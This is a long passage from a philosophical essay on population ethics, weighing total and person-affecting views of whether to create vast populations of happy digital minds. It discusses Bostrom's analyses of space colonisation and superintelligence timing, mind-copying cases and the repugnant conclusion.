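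The corporate view therefore offers the best case for inheritance. On this view, minds that grew up in human society and gradually took over its projects would have a better claim to be our successors than equally happy minds with no connection to us. This also fits Toby Handfield's argument that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. To the extent that those people care more about their projects than about who continues them, digital successors could satisfy them. But Handfield thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the end of the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between those reasons and their partial duties to go on living.

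Even if digital minds could inherit humanity's value, that would give us a reason to create only enough of them to carry it on, not a trillion. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek think neutralists concede too much at an earlier point. They object to the arguments of Frick and Finneron-Burns, who both assume that nobody can be harmed by never existing and that possible people therefore have no claim to existence.

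### Survival, delay and existing people

The difference between totalist and neutralist priorities is largest in the very long term, because a civilisation that spread through space could create far more than a trillion minds. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might extract 10⁴² operations per second from each, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. That would be enough to run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay in colonising the supercluster would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second.

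Bostrom also gives a cautious estimate without simulated minds. If 10 billion biological humans could live around each star, every second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. Including simulated minds therefore multiplies the number of possible lives by about 10¹⁵. Nobody has built anything like the technology required, and the estimates are speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the number of lives at stake to be modest.

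Bostrom argues that totalists should care more about making sure colonisation happens at all than about developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if colonisation would give us at least a billion years of good lives, raising the chance of achieving it by one percentage point is worth at least 10 million of those years. Totalists should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years if it reduces existential risk by one percentage point. Existential risks include human extinction and any other event that would permanently and drastically limit the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

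This conclusion does not require a strict total view. Bostrom thinks it still holds if we discount the future somewhat, adopt a broader account of well-being, or even assume that additional people add diminishing value. It depends on some significant part of what is good continuing to grow as good lives are added. Neutralists can resist the argument because they reject this assumption, which many views closer to the total view accept.

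Bostrom then applies a person-affecting version of utilitarianism to the same question. On this view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. If none of the roughly six billion people then alive would live to see the colonisation of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That would be a disaster on a scale similar to world poverty or disease, so preventing it would compete with other good causes rather than override them all.

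But some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from a digital future. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, given how often people have misjudged future technology. These people might gain much greater mental powers and perhaps billions of years of subjective life. It is uncertain whether one person could benefit that much. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but suggests that future technology might offer better ways to turn resources into well-being.

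On a person-affecting view, the stakes could still be astronomical if spare computing capacity could greatly benefit existing people. Suppose that capacity could either give a trillion new minds lives worth 60 units of welfare each or give each of 10 billion existing people an extra 6,000 units. Both options would add 60,000 billion units, so the total view ranks them equally, but a presentist would care only about the gains to existing people. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a person-affecting interest in expanding and extending human lives, but not in creating thriving digital populations for their own sake.

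Neutrality also changes what is urgent. A totalist has little reason to care which generation settles space, but someone who wants existing people to benefit must worry that those people will die of old age first. Bostrom concludes that person-affecting utilitarians have to balance speed against safety. They also have little reason to consider people who do not exist yet, because our actions change who will be conceived, so there are typically no future individuals whose well-being we could raise.

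He returned to this trade-off in a working paper on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when existing people should want someone to develop AI that far surpasses human abilities, given that it might kill everyone. He assumes that without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

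(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, launching it would be worthwhile only if the risk was below 33%. Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while researchers make the technology safer, though people would keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In most cases he models, the best delay is at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Discounting future years favours waiting longer. Giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

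Neutrality greatly changes how long a delay is justified, as Bostrom's two papers show. For totalists, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point can justify waiting 10 million years. For existing people who want to live as long as possible, even a risk of tens of percentage points may justify only a brief delay. Olle Häggström criticises the 2026 paper in *full speed ahead*, pointing out that in some cases it recommends launching immediately even when the risk is as high as 95%. He finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the long-term future should be a moral priority.

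When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he emphasised that it set aside the impersonal perspective and that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best overall. The paper also leaves out digital minds with moral status. This does not matter to a presentist, who ignores everyone who does not exist yet, but it does matter to a neutralist who accepts the procreation asymmetry. If launching superintelligence might lead to large numbers of miserable digital minds, she has a reason to be more cautious than Bostrom's model recommends. The prospect of happy digital minds would give her no similar reason to be less cautious.

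The 97% threshold is also troubling for a reason unrelated to future generations. Because the model adds up expected years of life, it treats a 95% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 95% of people in exchange for 1,400 years each for the survivors. Someone who cares only about existing people can reject that trade as unfair to those who die. The 2026 paper therefore shows what follows from combining neutrality with simple addition, and a different way of weighing existing people's interests could lead to greater caution.

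### Having value and giving a reason to create

Neutralists can accept that a future full of thriving digital minds would have value while denying that this value counts in favour of creating it. If the future had no value at all, it would not matter how well the minds live. Presentists come closest to accepting that the future has no value, but only until the minds exist.

Frick rejects the first claim and accepts the second with respect to the minds' happiness. Rabinowicz accepts only a weaker version of the second, in which added good lives affect how a future ranks without making it better. Broome rejects both claims if they are about goodness.

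The distinction also explains why neutralists disagree about extinction. Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) distinguishes several views. Equivalence views, such as Finneron-Burns's, hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the way it happens is bad. Further-loss views hold that something else important is also lost. Totalists and Frick agree on this, but totalists mean all the happy lives that would never begin, while Frick means humanity itself. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, and asymmetrists who deny that happiness can offset misery may be driven towards that view.

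## Rankings that critics call implausible

Critics of neutrality often describe two futures, work out how a neutralist must rank them and ask whether anyone could believe the result. For example, some asymmetrists conclude that the world would be better with nobody in it, which most people take as a sign of a mistake earlier in the argument. The essay *puzzles for everyone* argues that one strange ranking cannot refute a theory of population, because every such theory has strange consequences and the task is to find the least bad theory. It therefore matters which neutralists each objection affects and what they would have to give up to avoid it.

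### A scratched finger

Suppose Joyful Minds slightly lowered human well-being, so that each of the 10 billion people lived at 79.999 instead of 80. If a level of 80 stands for eighty equally good years, each person loses about nine hours. Together they lose 10 million units of well-being, while the trillion digital minds enjoy 90 trillion, or nine million units for every unit lost. Presentists and necessitarians still rank this future below Humans Only because they count only the humans, whose total falls from 800 billion to 799.99 billion. The ranking would be the same even if each digital mind lived at nine billion.

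Thornley describes a similar case, suggested by a referee. Everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person suffers the small pain of scratching a finger. On hard views, which forbid harming existing people in order to create happy ones, that person must not scratch the finger, however many wonderful lives depend on it. Hume wrote that reason does not forbid us to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. Thornley grants that Hume may be right, but thinks the preference does seem contrary to morality.

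These views count nothing in favor of creating the new minds, so any loss, even one of 0.001 units, decides the question. A neutralist might round such tiny losses down to zero, but that would produce only a tie, and ignoring a thousand of them would leave everyone a whole unit worse off.

A soft view helps more, since it permits society to launch the minds at a loss of nine hours per person but does not require it. People who believe in a neutral range can say something similar, because they consider this future incomparable with Humans Only.

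If a trillion happy minds can justify a loss of 0.001 units, they might also justify a large one. Pummer, whose view is soft, considers a choice between saving 100 existing people for certain and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people in the far future. The expected number of new lives is 100 billion. He finds it counterintuitive that we might give up saving the 100 for this chance, and points out that he is not committed to multiplying the chance by the number of lives. But he thinks it plausible that we could let the 100 die if the 10²⁰ people were very likely to result. Many people who like Narveson's slogan would not accept that.

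Neutralists cannot say that the prospect of happy minds obliges society to accept the loss of nine hours. Frick could require the scratched finger in Thornley's case because humanity would otherwise end, but humanity survives in both digital futures. This counts against neutrality, though it adds little to what neutralists already accept. Anyone who thinks society may leave the machines idle when creating the minds requires no sacrifice will hardly be shocked that it may also do so to avoid losing nine hours. The charge mostly brings us back to whether the goodness of a life gives us any reason to create it.

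### The direct appeal to good lives

Some critics think we can see the answer just by considering what a good life contains. *It's Good To Create Happy People* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks of his friends, of cities and cliffs and dances, and of a curb he used to sit on after school, and says that the chance to have been alive among such things seems to him "incredibly precious". He then imagines that a man named Wilbur has a machine that can create people and show him beforehand the life each would have. Wilbur looks through Carlsmith's life, including its pains and disappointments, and gives up a pleasant afternoon walk to create him. Carlsmith says he would thank Wilbur as he would thank someone who had saved his life. He then imagines having the machine himself and deciding whether to give up a walk to create a man named Michael. He does not feel neutral,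 because Michael's life would mean as much to Michael as his own does to him, but he does not claim that he would wrong Michael by going for the walk.

Pummer can agree with most of this. He thinks that the gratitude of happy people counts in favour of creating them, but that this reason is merely "enticing", meaning that it makes an act attractive without making it a fault not to do it. Leaving Michael uncreated would not even be mean, unkind or irrational, because no Michael would exist to be treated unkindly. A neutralist could also question the thought experiment, because looking through a life in such detail makes it hard not to imagine that Michael already exists and is about to lose everything on the screen. If he did exist, neutralists would agree that he had a claim to it.

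William MacAskill makes a similar appeal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks of happy children, imagines them going on to happy, rewarding adult lives, and asks whether the world is at least a little better because they exist, even ignoring their effects on others. He finds it intuitive that it is. But children who already exist have futures to lose, and neutralists care about those futures as much as anyone else does. The example supports MacAskill only if we still have the intuition when we compare the children's lives with their never having existed.

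MacAskill also claims that any argument for thinking it bad to create a life of suffering would be a good argument for thinking it good to create a flourishing one. This is too strong. Narveson argues that a miserable child exists to complain about being created, while a happy child who is never created does not exist to complain. That supports thinking it bad to create the miserable child, but not thinking it good to create the happy one. MacAskill's point works better against people who say only that a miserable life is bad for whoever lives it.

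*It's Good To Create Happy People* includes a different objection, that the reasoning behind neutrality implies that reviving a dead woman would not benefit her, because she would not otherwise exist. Neutralists can reply that she has a life in both cases, and that the longer one is better for her. They could likewise say that restoring a deleted mind from a backup gives an existing individual more life, while starting a new mind on the same machine does not.

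The essay also argues in two steps that adding happy lives is good. Creating a new person, Frank, with a well-being level of 100 while giving an existing person, Bob, 50 extra units seems to improve the world. Taking the 50 units away from Bob and giving Frank 100,000 more seems to improve it again. After both steps, the only difference from the original world is that Frank exists and is very happy. If both steps are improvements and "better than" is transitive, adding a very happy person makes the world better.

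The second step affects only individuals who exist either way, so a neutralist's answer depends on the first. If the neutral range has no upper limit, no gain for Bob is large enough to make the first step an improvement, which is greedy neutrality again. If the range ends at 100, both steps are improvements, but this is unsurprising because a neutralist with that range already accepts that adding a mind above 100 makes the world better. The argument therefore shows that one cannot be neutral about all happy people and also hold that the world improves whenever existing people gain enough and the newcomers are happy.

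### Different minds

Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, discusses another of MacAskill's arguments, about a couple with three options. They can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines because the mother has a vitamin deficiency, or wait until she has taken supplements and have a child without migraines. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one is exactly as good as having the other, yet it is clearly better to wait. The argument has the same form as Broome's proof, and neutralists who consider additions incomparable can give the same reply. But Broome compared one individual at two levels of well-being, whereas the couple will conceive a different child if they wait, so waiting would not have been better for the child with migraines.

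The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Person-Affecting or Suffering-Focused?* illustrates Parfit's non-identity problem with two cases. A pregnant woman can take a harmless drug that will prevent her child from developing a terrible disease. Another woman, not yet pregnant, can avoid having a child with the disease by waiting a short time to conceive. Both women seem to have a reason to act. The drug is better for the first woman's child. But if the second woman waited, the child with the disease would never exist, so conceiving now does not leave that child worse off, as long as its life is worth living.

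The same problem affects large-scale decisions. In Pummer's example, reducing carbon emissions would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but would make life much better for the trillions who live two or more centuries from now. It would also change when and how people conceive children, and these changes would spread until nobody alive in two centuries would have existed without the policy. If we carry on as usual, none of those future people can say that the policy would have been better for them. MacAskill concludes that neutralists must regard all such long-term interventions as equally worthwhile.

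Software developers would run into the problem whenever a change of design produced different minds. Suppose one design would create a trillion minds with a well-being of 60 each, and another would create a trillion wholly different minds at 90, with humans at 80 in either case. The second future contains 30 trillion more units of well-being, but the minds at 60 could not have been better off. Necessitarians could prefer Joyful Minds to Content Minds when the same minds were bound to exist. Here they have no basis for preferring the second future, even if society is committed to launching one population or the other, because no particular digital mind exists in both futures.

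Wide views require society to choose the happier design, because they pair each mind at 60 with a counterpart at 90. Individuals with no counterpart still count as extra, so their happiness gives society no reason to create them. If the choice were between a trillion minds at 60 and two trillion different minds at 50, half of the larger population would count as 10 units worse off than their counterparts, and the other half would count as extra. A wide view would favour the smaller population, even though its total happiness would be 60 trillion, compared with 100 trillion for the larger one.

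These verdicts are attractive but difficult to justify in person-affecting terms. Anyone who thinks that existing cannot be better for a mind than never existing must give up the person-affecting restriction to prefer the happier design, because that design is not better for any particular mind. Pummer considers a choice between creating Amy and creating a happier person, Bobby. One could say that creating Amy is worse for the collection "Amy and Bobby", but a collection is not an individual and has no point of view from which to object.

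Wolfendale replies that MacAskill mistakes a question about obligations for one about ranking outcomes. If the couple have a child, they should conceive it so as to avoid the migraines, but this conditional obligation does not require them to have a child or to rank childlessness against anything. Similarly, we can have obligations to "those who come after us", whoever they turn out to be, as a hotel can owe a clean room to its next guest. Philosophers call such obligations de dicto because they attach to whoever fits a description, whereas de re obligations concern a particular individual. A developer might owe "the minds I create" the best lives she can give them without owing it to anyone to create minds.

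In his dissertation, Frick tries to reconcile the procreation asymmetry with non-identity cases, and his contrastive reasons lead to a similar result. He holds that the standards for two possible minds are of the same kind, so a developer should create the mind that would meet its standard more fully. Pummer doubts that the standards are relevantly alike, because a less happy mind cannot complain that someone else would have been happier. He suspects that combining the asymmetry with a duty always to create the happier of two people requires appealing to something other than particular people's complaints against our choice.

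His own solution depends on why one life is better than another. Suppose we can create Amy, with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering; Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering; or nobody. Amy's life would be well worth living, so she would have no overall complaint about being created. But she would have a partial complaint about her suffering, which gives us a requiring reason not to create her. Her 60 years of happiness are enough to justify creating her despite this reason if the alternative is to create nobody, but not if the alternative is Bobby, who would be just as happy. It is therefore wrong to create Amy when we could have created Bobby, even though it would be permissible to create neither.

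This explanation does not apply when the lives differ only in happiness. Suppose Amy would have 40 years of happiness, Bobby would have 60, and neither would suffer. Amy would not have even a partial complaint, so Pummer concludes that we may create either. He would therefore let society choose the design at 60 over the design at 90 if no mind in either would suffer. He knows that many people would disagree, but suspects that they are not really imagining lives free of suffering, with no boredom, sadness or frustrated desires.

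That may be a good explanation of our intuitions about humans, but it is less convincing for digital minds. If designers can shift the balance of a mind's experience towards enjoyment, as Shulman and Bostrom envisage, they might create minds that never suffer. Someone who imagines such minds, and still thinks it wrong to choose 60 when 90 would require no extra sacrifice, has an intuition that Pummer's explanation does not explain away.

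When both lives contain the same amount of suffering, Pummer agrees that we should create the happier one. He adds the principle that happiness that justifies creating someone also "silences" the reason their suffering gives not to create them. Bobby's extra happiness silences much of the reason against creating him, while the reason against creating Amy remains at full strength, so the balance favours creating Bobby.

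Suppose that every mind, whether at 60 or at 90, would suffer one brief pain. The principle then requires society to choose 90, as expected, but only because of the pain. Without it, society could choose either. The reason to prefer 90 could be no stronger than the reason the pain gives against creating the less happy minds, so a minor inconvenience might outweigh it. If we object to the first design because its minds have 30 fewer units of happiness, the principle seems to depend on the wrong thing.

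Another approach holds that a mind has a complaint if its lifetime happiness falls below some adequate standard. Pummer objects with an example in which opening your fridge for a slice of watermelon would also cause Amy to appear in a remote place, live one moderately happy day and die peacefully at sunset. If falling far short of the standard gives her a serious complaint, opening the fridge would be wrong, which he finds hard to believe. Many digital minds could have lives this short. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests replacing person-affecting views with a priority on reducing suffering, which would explain why the woman should wait to conceive. But this priority would not give society a reason to prefer 90 to 60 if neither design involves suffering.

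The charge therefore counts against narrow views, whose defenders can only try to explain away the intuition. Other neutralists can avoid it by accepting that there is a reason to create happier minds rather than less happy ones, even though this reason is not owed to any of those minds. They can still be neutral about whether to create anyone, but it is harder for them to claim that morality is only about what we do to particular individuals.

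### Mostly happy futures

Adding one million digital minds at −50 to Joyful Minds makes about one digital mind in a million miserable and lowers the total only from 90,800 billion units to 90,799.95 billion. A presentist who accepts the procreation asymmetry ignores the trillion happy minds but subtracts 0.05 billion for the miserable ones from the humans' 800 billion. That leaves 799.95 billion, so the presentist ranks this future below Humans Only.

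If we remove the humans from both futures, an empty world, which scores zero, ranks above a world where 999,999 in every million minds live at 90, which scores less than zero. *It's Good To Create Happy People* argues that, on the same reasoning, an early end to life on Earth would be welcome even if nearly everyone could expect a wonderful life.

Thornley calls views "very hard" if they never permit us to create happy lives when doing so would also create some miserable ones. Pummer shows that applying the same reasoning within a life can lead to an even more extreme view. If Amy's suffering counts against creating her and her happiness does not count at all, it is wrong to create her even if she would suffer only a little in an overwhelmingly happy life. Pummer finds this deeply implausible. He is also willing to press a button that would create billions of very happy people on a distant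 planet along with one person whose life is marginally not worth living.

Neutralists can avoid these results by letting happiness offset misery without counting in its own right. According to Pummer, Teruji Thomas holds a view of this kind, on which the happiness of new lives gives us permitting reasons to create them and their misery gives us requiring reasons not to. The million miserable minds would have 50 million units of misery between them. If each unit of happiness offset one unit of misery, about 556,000 minds at 90 would be enough to make creating the whole group permissible. Adding more happy minds would not make creating it a duty.

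Offsetting has to apply to the difference between two options. Otherwise the trillion happy minds, with 90 trillion units between them, could justify adding almost 1.8 trillion minds at −50 for no purpose. The mixed future adds both happy and miserable lives to Humans Only, so the happy lives can offset the misery. It adds only misery to the original Joyful Minds, so nothing offsets it. If all three futures are available, society may choose Humans Only or Joyful Minds but not the mixed future. If it cannot create the happy minds without the miserable ones, it may choose Humans Only or the mixed future.

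The next question is how much happiness it takes to offset a given amount of misery, and whose happiness it must be. On Thomas's view, as Pummer describes it, reasons depend on how good or bad each life is overall, so suffering within a happy life gives no reason against creating that life. Pummer counts the suffering in every life, but thinks that happiness justifies it more easily when both belong to the same individual. He suspects that billions of very happy people could justify creating one person with 60 years of unrelieved suffering, but that no number of marginally happy people could. If the trillion digital minds in the mixed future had a welfare level of 0.1 instead of 90, the total view would still favour creating them, because their 100 billion units of happiness would far exceed the 50 million units of misery, but Pummer would probably disagree.

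Developers who do not know how a mind will fare face a similar question. Pummer imagines that creating Amy has a 99% chance of producing 60 years of happiness and a 1% chance of producing six months of suffering. Following Thomas, Pummer says the high chance of happiness gives a strong permitting reason, which outweighs the weaker requiring reason not to create her that comes from the small risk of misery. The opposing argument, that the risk is wrong to take because the happy outcome is merely permissible and the bad one is wrong, would rule out creating almost anyone.

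The obvious objection to offsetting is that any consideration strong enough to justify creating a million miserable minds must also be a reason to create happy ones. Pummer replies that a consideration can permit an act without requiring it, and gives examples of rescue. If you could save a stranger only by losing your legs, that loss would make it permissible not to save them. But it would not oblige you to keep your legs, since you could still choose to make the sacrifice.

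The analogy is imperfect because your legs are yours to give up, but the happiness of the trillion minds does not belong to the developer, so it is less obvious why she may forgo it. A neutralist would reply that it belongs to no one until the minds exist. That makes the view coherent and removes the conclusion that an empty world is better than an almost wholly happy one. Critics can still object that society would do nothing wrong by choosing the empty world, but this is no longer a separate problem about misery, since neutralists would also permit that choice if every life were happy.

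### One mind that becomes two

All of these views depend on our being able to tell whether an individual is new. Thornley's fission argument questions whether we always can. He adapts a case from Parfit, imagining surgeons who transplant each half of a person's brain into a replica of her body. The software equivalent would be to pause a running mind, copy its state onto a second machine and let both versions continue. Suppose that a digital mind called Anna can either live undivided or split into two, Lefty and Righty, who both inherit her memories and stream of consciousness. The table shows Thornley's three ways of splitting her, with the well-being before the split and in each branch after it.

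| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 (whole life) | none exists | none exists |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are both new individuals, hard views forbid Split A, because Anna's own well-being falls from 80 to 70. But Split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty existed after the operation, Anna would have everything that matters in survival, with 100 units of well-being still to come. Adding Righty takes none of that away, and as Parfit asked, "how could a double success be a failure?" A hard view would prevent something that is better for the only existing individual and good for everyone else involved. Soft views would permit Split A but also permit refusing it. Thornley thinks that a view that forbids Split A or permits refusing it doesn't deserve to be called person-affecting.

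The two branches are exactly alike at the moment of the split, so it would be arbitrary to call only one of them new. One could compromise by giving each branch's well-being half the usual weight. Split C would then be worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, and a hard view would still forbid choosing it over No Split, which is worth 80. Thornley argues that Split C is better for Anna than No Split, so the compromise forbids the better option for her. In Split B, Lefty's branch alone would bring her total to 100, and Righty's existence cannot make her worse off, so Split B is better for her than No Split. Split C is better still, because it contains 130 units of well-being instead of 110 and distributes them more equally.

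The remaining option is to say that neither branch is new, so the well-being of both counts in full. Person-affecting theorists can then endorse all three splits, but copying a happy mind becomes a way of benefiting it, and they again face the problems they hoped only totalists would face.

One such conclusion is that we ought to replace a population of wonderful lives with a vastly larger one of lives barely worth living. Suppose that the trillion digital minds in Joyful Minds have just begun to run, each with a life at well-being 90 ahead of it. Society could instead split every mind into a thousand branches at 0.1. Each original mind would then give rise to 100 units instead of 90, so anyone who counts the branches and adds up their well-being must favour the split. We might also have to create a happy new branch of an existing mind rather than relieve a different person's suffering, if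 the branch would gain slightly more. Thornley also imagines humans who reproduce by splitting, like amoebae. In that case, person-affecting theorists who add up well-being and chances in the same way as totalists would require the whole present generation to accept lives barely worth living for a less than one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a very long future.

For digital minds, counting branches in full could largely undo neutrality in practice. Once society had created one happy mind, neutralists who count this way would have no reason to start a second from scratch, but a very strong reason to make a trillion copies of the first. If each copy had a welfare of 60 and the project lowered every human's welfare by 10 units, the copies' 60,000 billion units would far outweigh the humans' loss of 100 billion. Society would then be obliged to create something very like Costly Minds,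 one mind at a time.

One reply is that the problem lies in adding up well-being, since perhaps no number of lives at 0.1 can make up for the loss of a life at 90. Thornley agrees that other rules for combining well-being would avoid some of these results, but points out that impersonal theorists could adopt the same rules and avoid the original versions too. Person-affecting theorists would then have no advantage.

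Another reply is that Anna has a fixed amount of self-interested concern to divide among her successors, so having more of them does not multiply the benefit to her. Thornley tests this with a case in which only Lefty will exist by default, at −100. Anna can also bring about Righty at −10, but doing so would lower Lefty to −180. If her concern is divided equally, the change counts as an improvement, from −100 to an average of −95. Yet it almost doubles the total suffering and seems clearly worse for her.

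A more natural reply is that splitting is better for the minds that split, whereas totalism demands sacrifices for the sake of strangers. Thornley answers that the mass split looks worse in one respect, because every mind living at 0.1 afterward is a continuation of someone who would otherwise have had a wonderful life, while most of the people with mediocre lives in the totalist's version would otherwise not have existed. On the sacrifice by the present generation, he admits that he has no arguments left and says only that the thought that he himself might enjoy the distant benefits gives him little comfort.

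How much the dilemma matters depends on what attracted someone to a person-affecting view. Some were convinced by the principle that an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for someone. They can count every branch in full and accept the consequences, since splitting is better for the minds that split. Others wanted to avoid sacrificing existing people for an enormous population, and the dilemma is a bigger problem for them. Because human beings do not split, they could dismiss it as fanciful while all minds were biological. But a digital population might grow mainly by copying, and then the rule for counting copies would determine most of what neutrality implies.

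## The total view's own costs, and positions in between

Most people who object that neutrality ranks outcomes implausibly believe that good lives make the world better, and the total view is the simplest theory on which this is true. Totalists have no trouble with the cases of scratched fingers, rival designs or copied minds, because they only have to add up well-being. But their view has implications that many people find at least as hard to accept as anything that follows from Narveson's slogan, and digital minds would make several of them relevant to real decisions.

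### Handing everything over

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from every sacrifice than other people lose by it. He objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Parfit found it hard to picture a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population could gain just as much in total. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could gain that much either by having far better lives than humans or by being far more numerous.

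In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so the energy one human uses in a year could sustain 120. If a year in a digital life at level 60 is worth three-quarters of a year in a human life at level 80, diverting the energy produces 90 times as much well-being as it destroys. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, we ought to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries once they exist, and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful to them. In Content Minds, adding about 13.3 billion minds at level 60, a 1.3% increase in the digital population, would offset the loss of the humans' 800 billion units in the total.

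Neutralists are in less danger, but only before the minds exist. Once the minds are running, presentists count them just as they count humans, and those who add up well-being reach the same result as totalists. Before then, neutralists can refuse to create the minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued along these lines in 2010 that the prospect of beings with a dominant claim on our resources gives us a reason to oppose creating them. Totalists have to weigh that reason against the good lives the beings would lead.

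Rejecting utilitarianism helps only partly. Many moral theories treat giving away everything one owns as admirable but not required, and forbid taking other people's property. But Shulman and Bostrom show that ordinary political principles lead to similar problems. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds with an equal claim to it multiply quickly. An equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, though a digital mind might live on it. If the government instead gave priority to whoever benefited most, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Equal votes would also give the digital majority control of taxes and property law.

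### Stepping aside for better successors

Humans could also choose to be replaced. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that once we can design artificial creatures who live much better lives than ours with fewer resources, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests instead that each human generation might be smaller than the last, with artificial company for the final one. He thinks it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life too, since this would end the suffering of wild animals.

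The argument starts from the widely shared belief that we should not make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more, even if our choice changes who will be born, so it does not assume the total view. For example, continuing to heat the planet for profit would be wrong even if its victims would not otherwise have existed. Shiller then asks why we should not also have a reason to make future generations much better off by giving up a little ourselves. When every choice produces different people, nobody's well-being goes up or down, so it does not help to reply that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it. Here "lowering" can only mean choosing the less happy population, and a duty not to do that is already a duty to choose the happier one.

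This creates a difficulty for neutralists who solved the problem of different designs by preferring the happier minds. Suppose the next generation could consist of 10 billion human children at welfare level 80 or 10 billion digital minds at level 90. Wide views and Frick's contrastive reasons both favour the digital minds, although neither implies that anyone must create a next generation. Frick can weigh the final value of humanity against those reasons. Narrow views avoid the conclusion, but they also let society choose the less happy design in other cases.

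Shiller considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that a token number of humans in small communities would preserve whatever value lies in the species. He also accepts that a reader may take the argument as a refutation of its assumptions.

Its most doubtful assumption is that the present generation would lose little by being replaced. Many people would regard the end of their families and traditions as one of the greatest losses they could suffer, even if they lived out their own lives in comfort. Shiller attributes these attachments to bias, like favouritism towards one's own sex or race. But people would still suffer the loss even if an outsider disapproved of the attachment behind it, and the principle Shiller relies on applies only when the loss is comparatively small.

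### Ninety trillion dull lives

The total view also implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius states it as the claim that for any population with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare, other things being equal. Joyful Minds contains 90.8 trillion units of well-being, so on the total view, a future with no humans and more than 90.8 trillion digital minds living at level 1 would be better.

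Choosing between many minds with low well-being and fewer with high well-being is a thought experiment for human beings, but software designers could face the choice when deciding how to use limited hardware. Totalists would have to favor whichever minds produce the most total well-being on that hardware. Minds at level 1 would produce more than minds at level 90 if each needed less than one-ninetieth as much hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think the most efficient size of mind may be tiny or gigantic. If it is tiny, they add, the world's insects may already have a greater capacity for welfare than its humans.

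William MacAskill thinks the arguments for the total view are fairly strong, but several of its other implications trouble him. He lists them in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. One is the "very repugnant conclusion". On the total view, a future with a trillion digital minds in torment at −60 would be better than Joyful Minds if it also contained more than 150.8 trillion minds at level 1. Another is fanaticism, which follows when totalists also choose by expected value. They would give up the certainty of Joyful Minds for a one-in-a-million chance of something more than a million times as good, even if they otherwise got nothing. If the prize were large enough, they would take the gamble even if losing meant universal misery.

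A totalist may reply that nobody can picture 90 trillion lives, so our reaction to them is weak evidence. The reply has some force, but the same doubt applies to any feeling that a trillion happy lives would be magnificent. Philosophers have not settled whether a good theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion. Baker (2024) disagrees with an earlier paper by Zuber and colleagues and observes that many philosophers still believe it must. These philosophers also want to avoid the mirror image, that for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.

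### What the impossibility theorems prove

The total view would be easier to reject if some theory avoided all these results and had no odd ones of its own. Several proofs in population ethics each show that no theory can satisfy every principle on a short list of attractive principles. The best known concerns the repugnant conclusion. It takes the same two steps as Arrhenius's argument about person-affecting views but doesn't rely on any claim about who benefits from existing. It starts with a trillion digital minds at welfare level 90 and no humans.

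1. Raise every one of them to 91 and add 999 trillion minds at level 1. All the original minds are better off and the new ones have lives worth living, so the result is surely at least as good.
2. Now share well-being out so that all 1,000 trillion minds live at 1.1. The same individuals exist, the total rises from 1,090 to 1,100 trillion units, and inequality disappears, so this is surely an improvement.

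If "better than" is transitive, the steps imply that 1,000 trillion minds at welfare level 1.1 are better than a trillion at 90. Anyone who denies this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or transitivity.

Totalists accept both steps and the conclusion. People who believe in a neutral range reject the first step, because Helpful Minds makes the same kind of change to Humans Only and they don't consider Helpful Minds at least as good, which is greedy neutrality again. Necessitarians accept each step when it is the only choice on offer, but they also prefer the original trillion minds to the final population, because those minds' welfare would fall from 90 to 1.1, so their preferences form a cycle.

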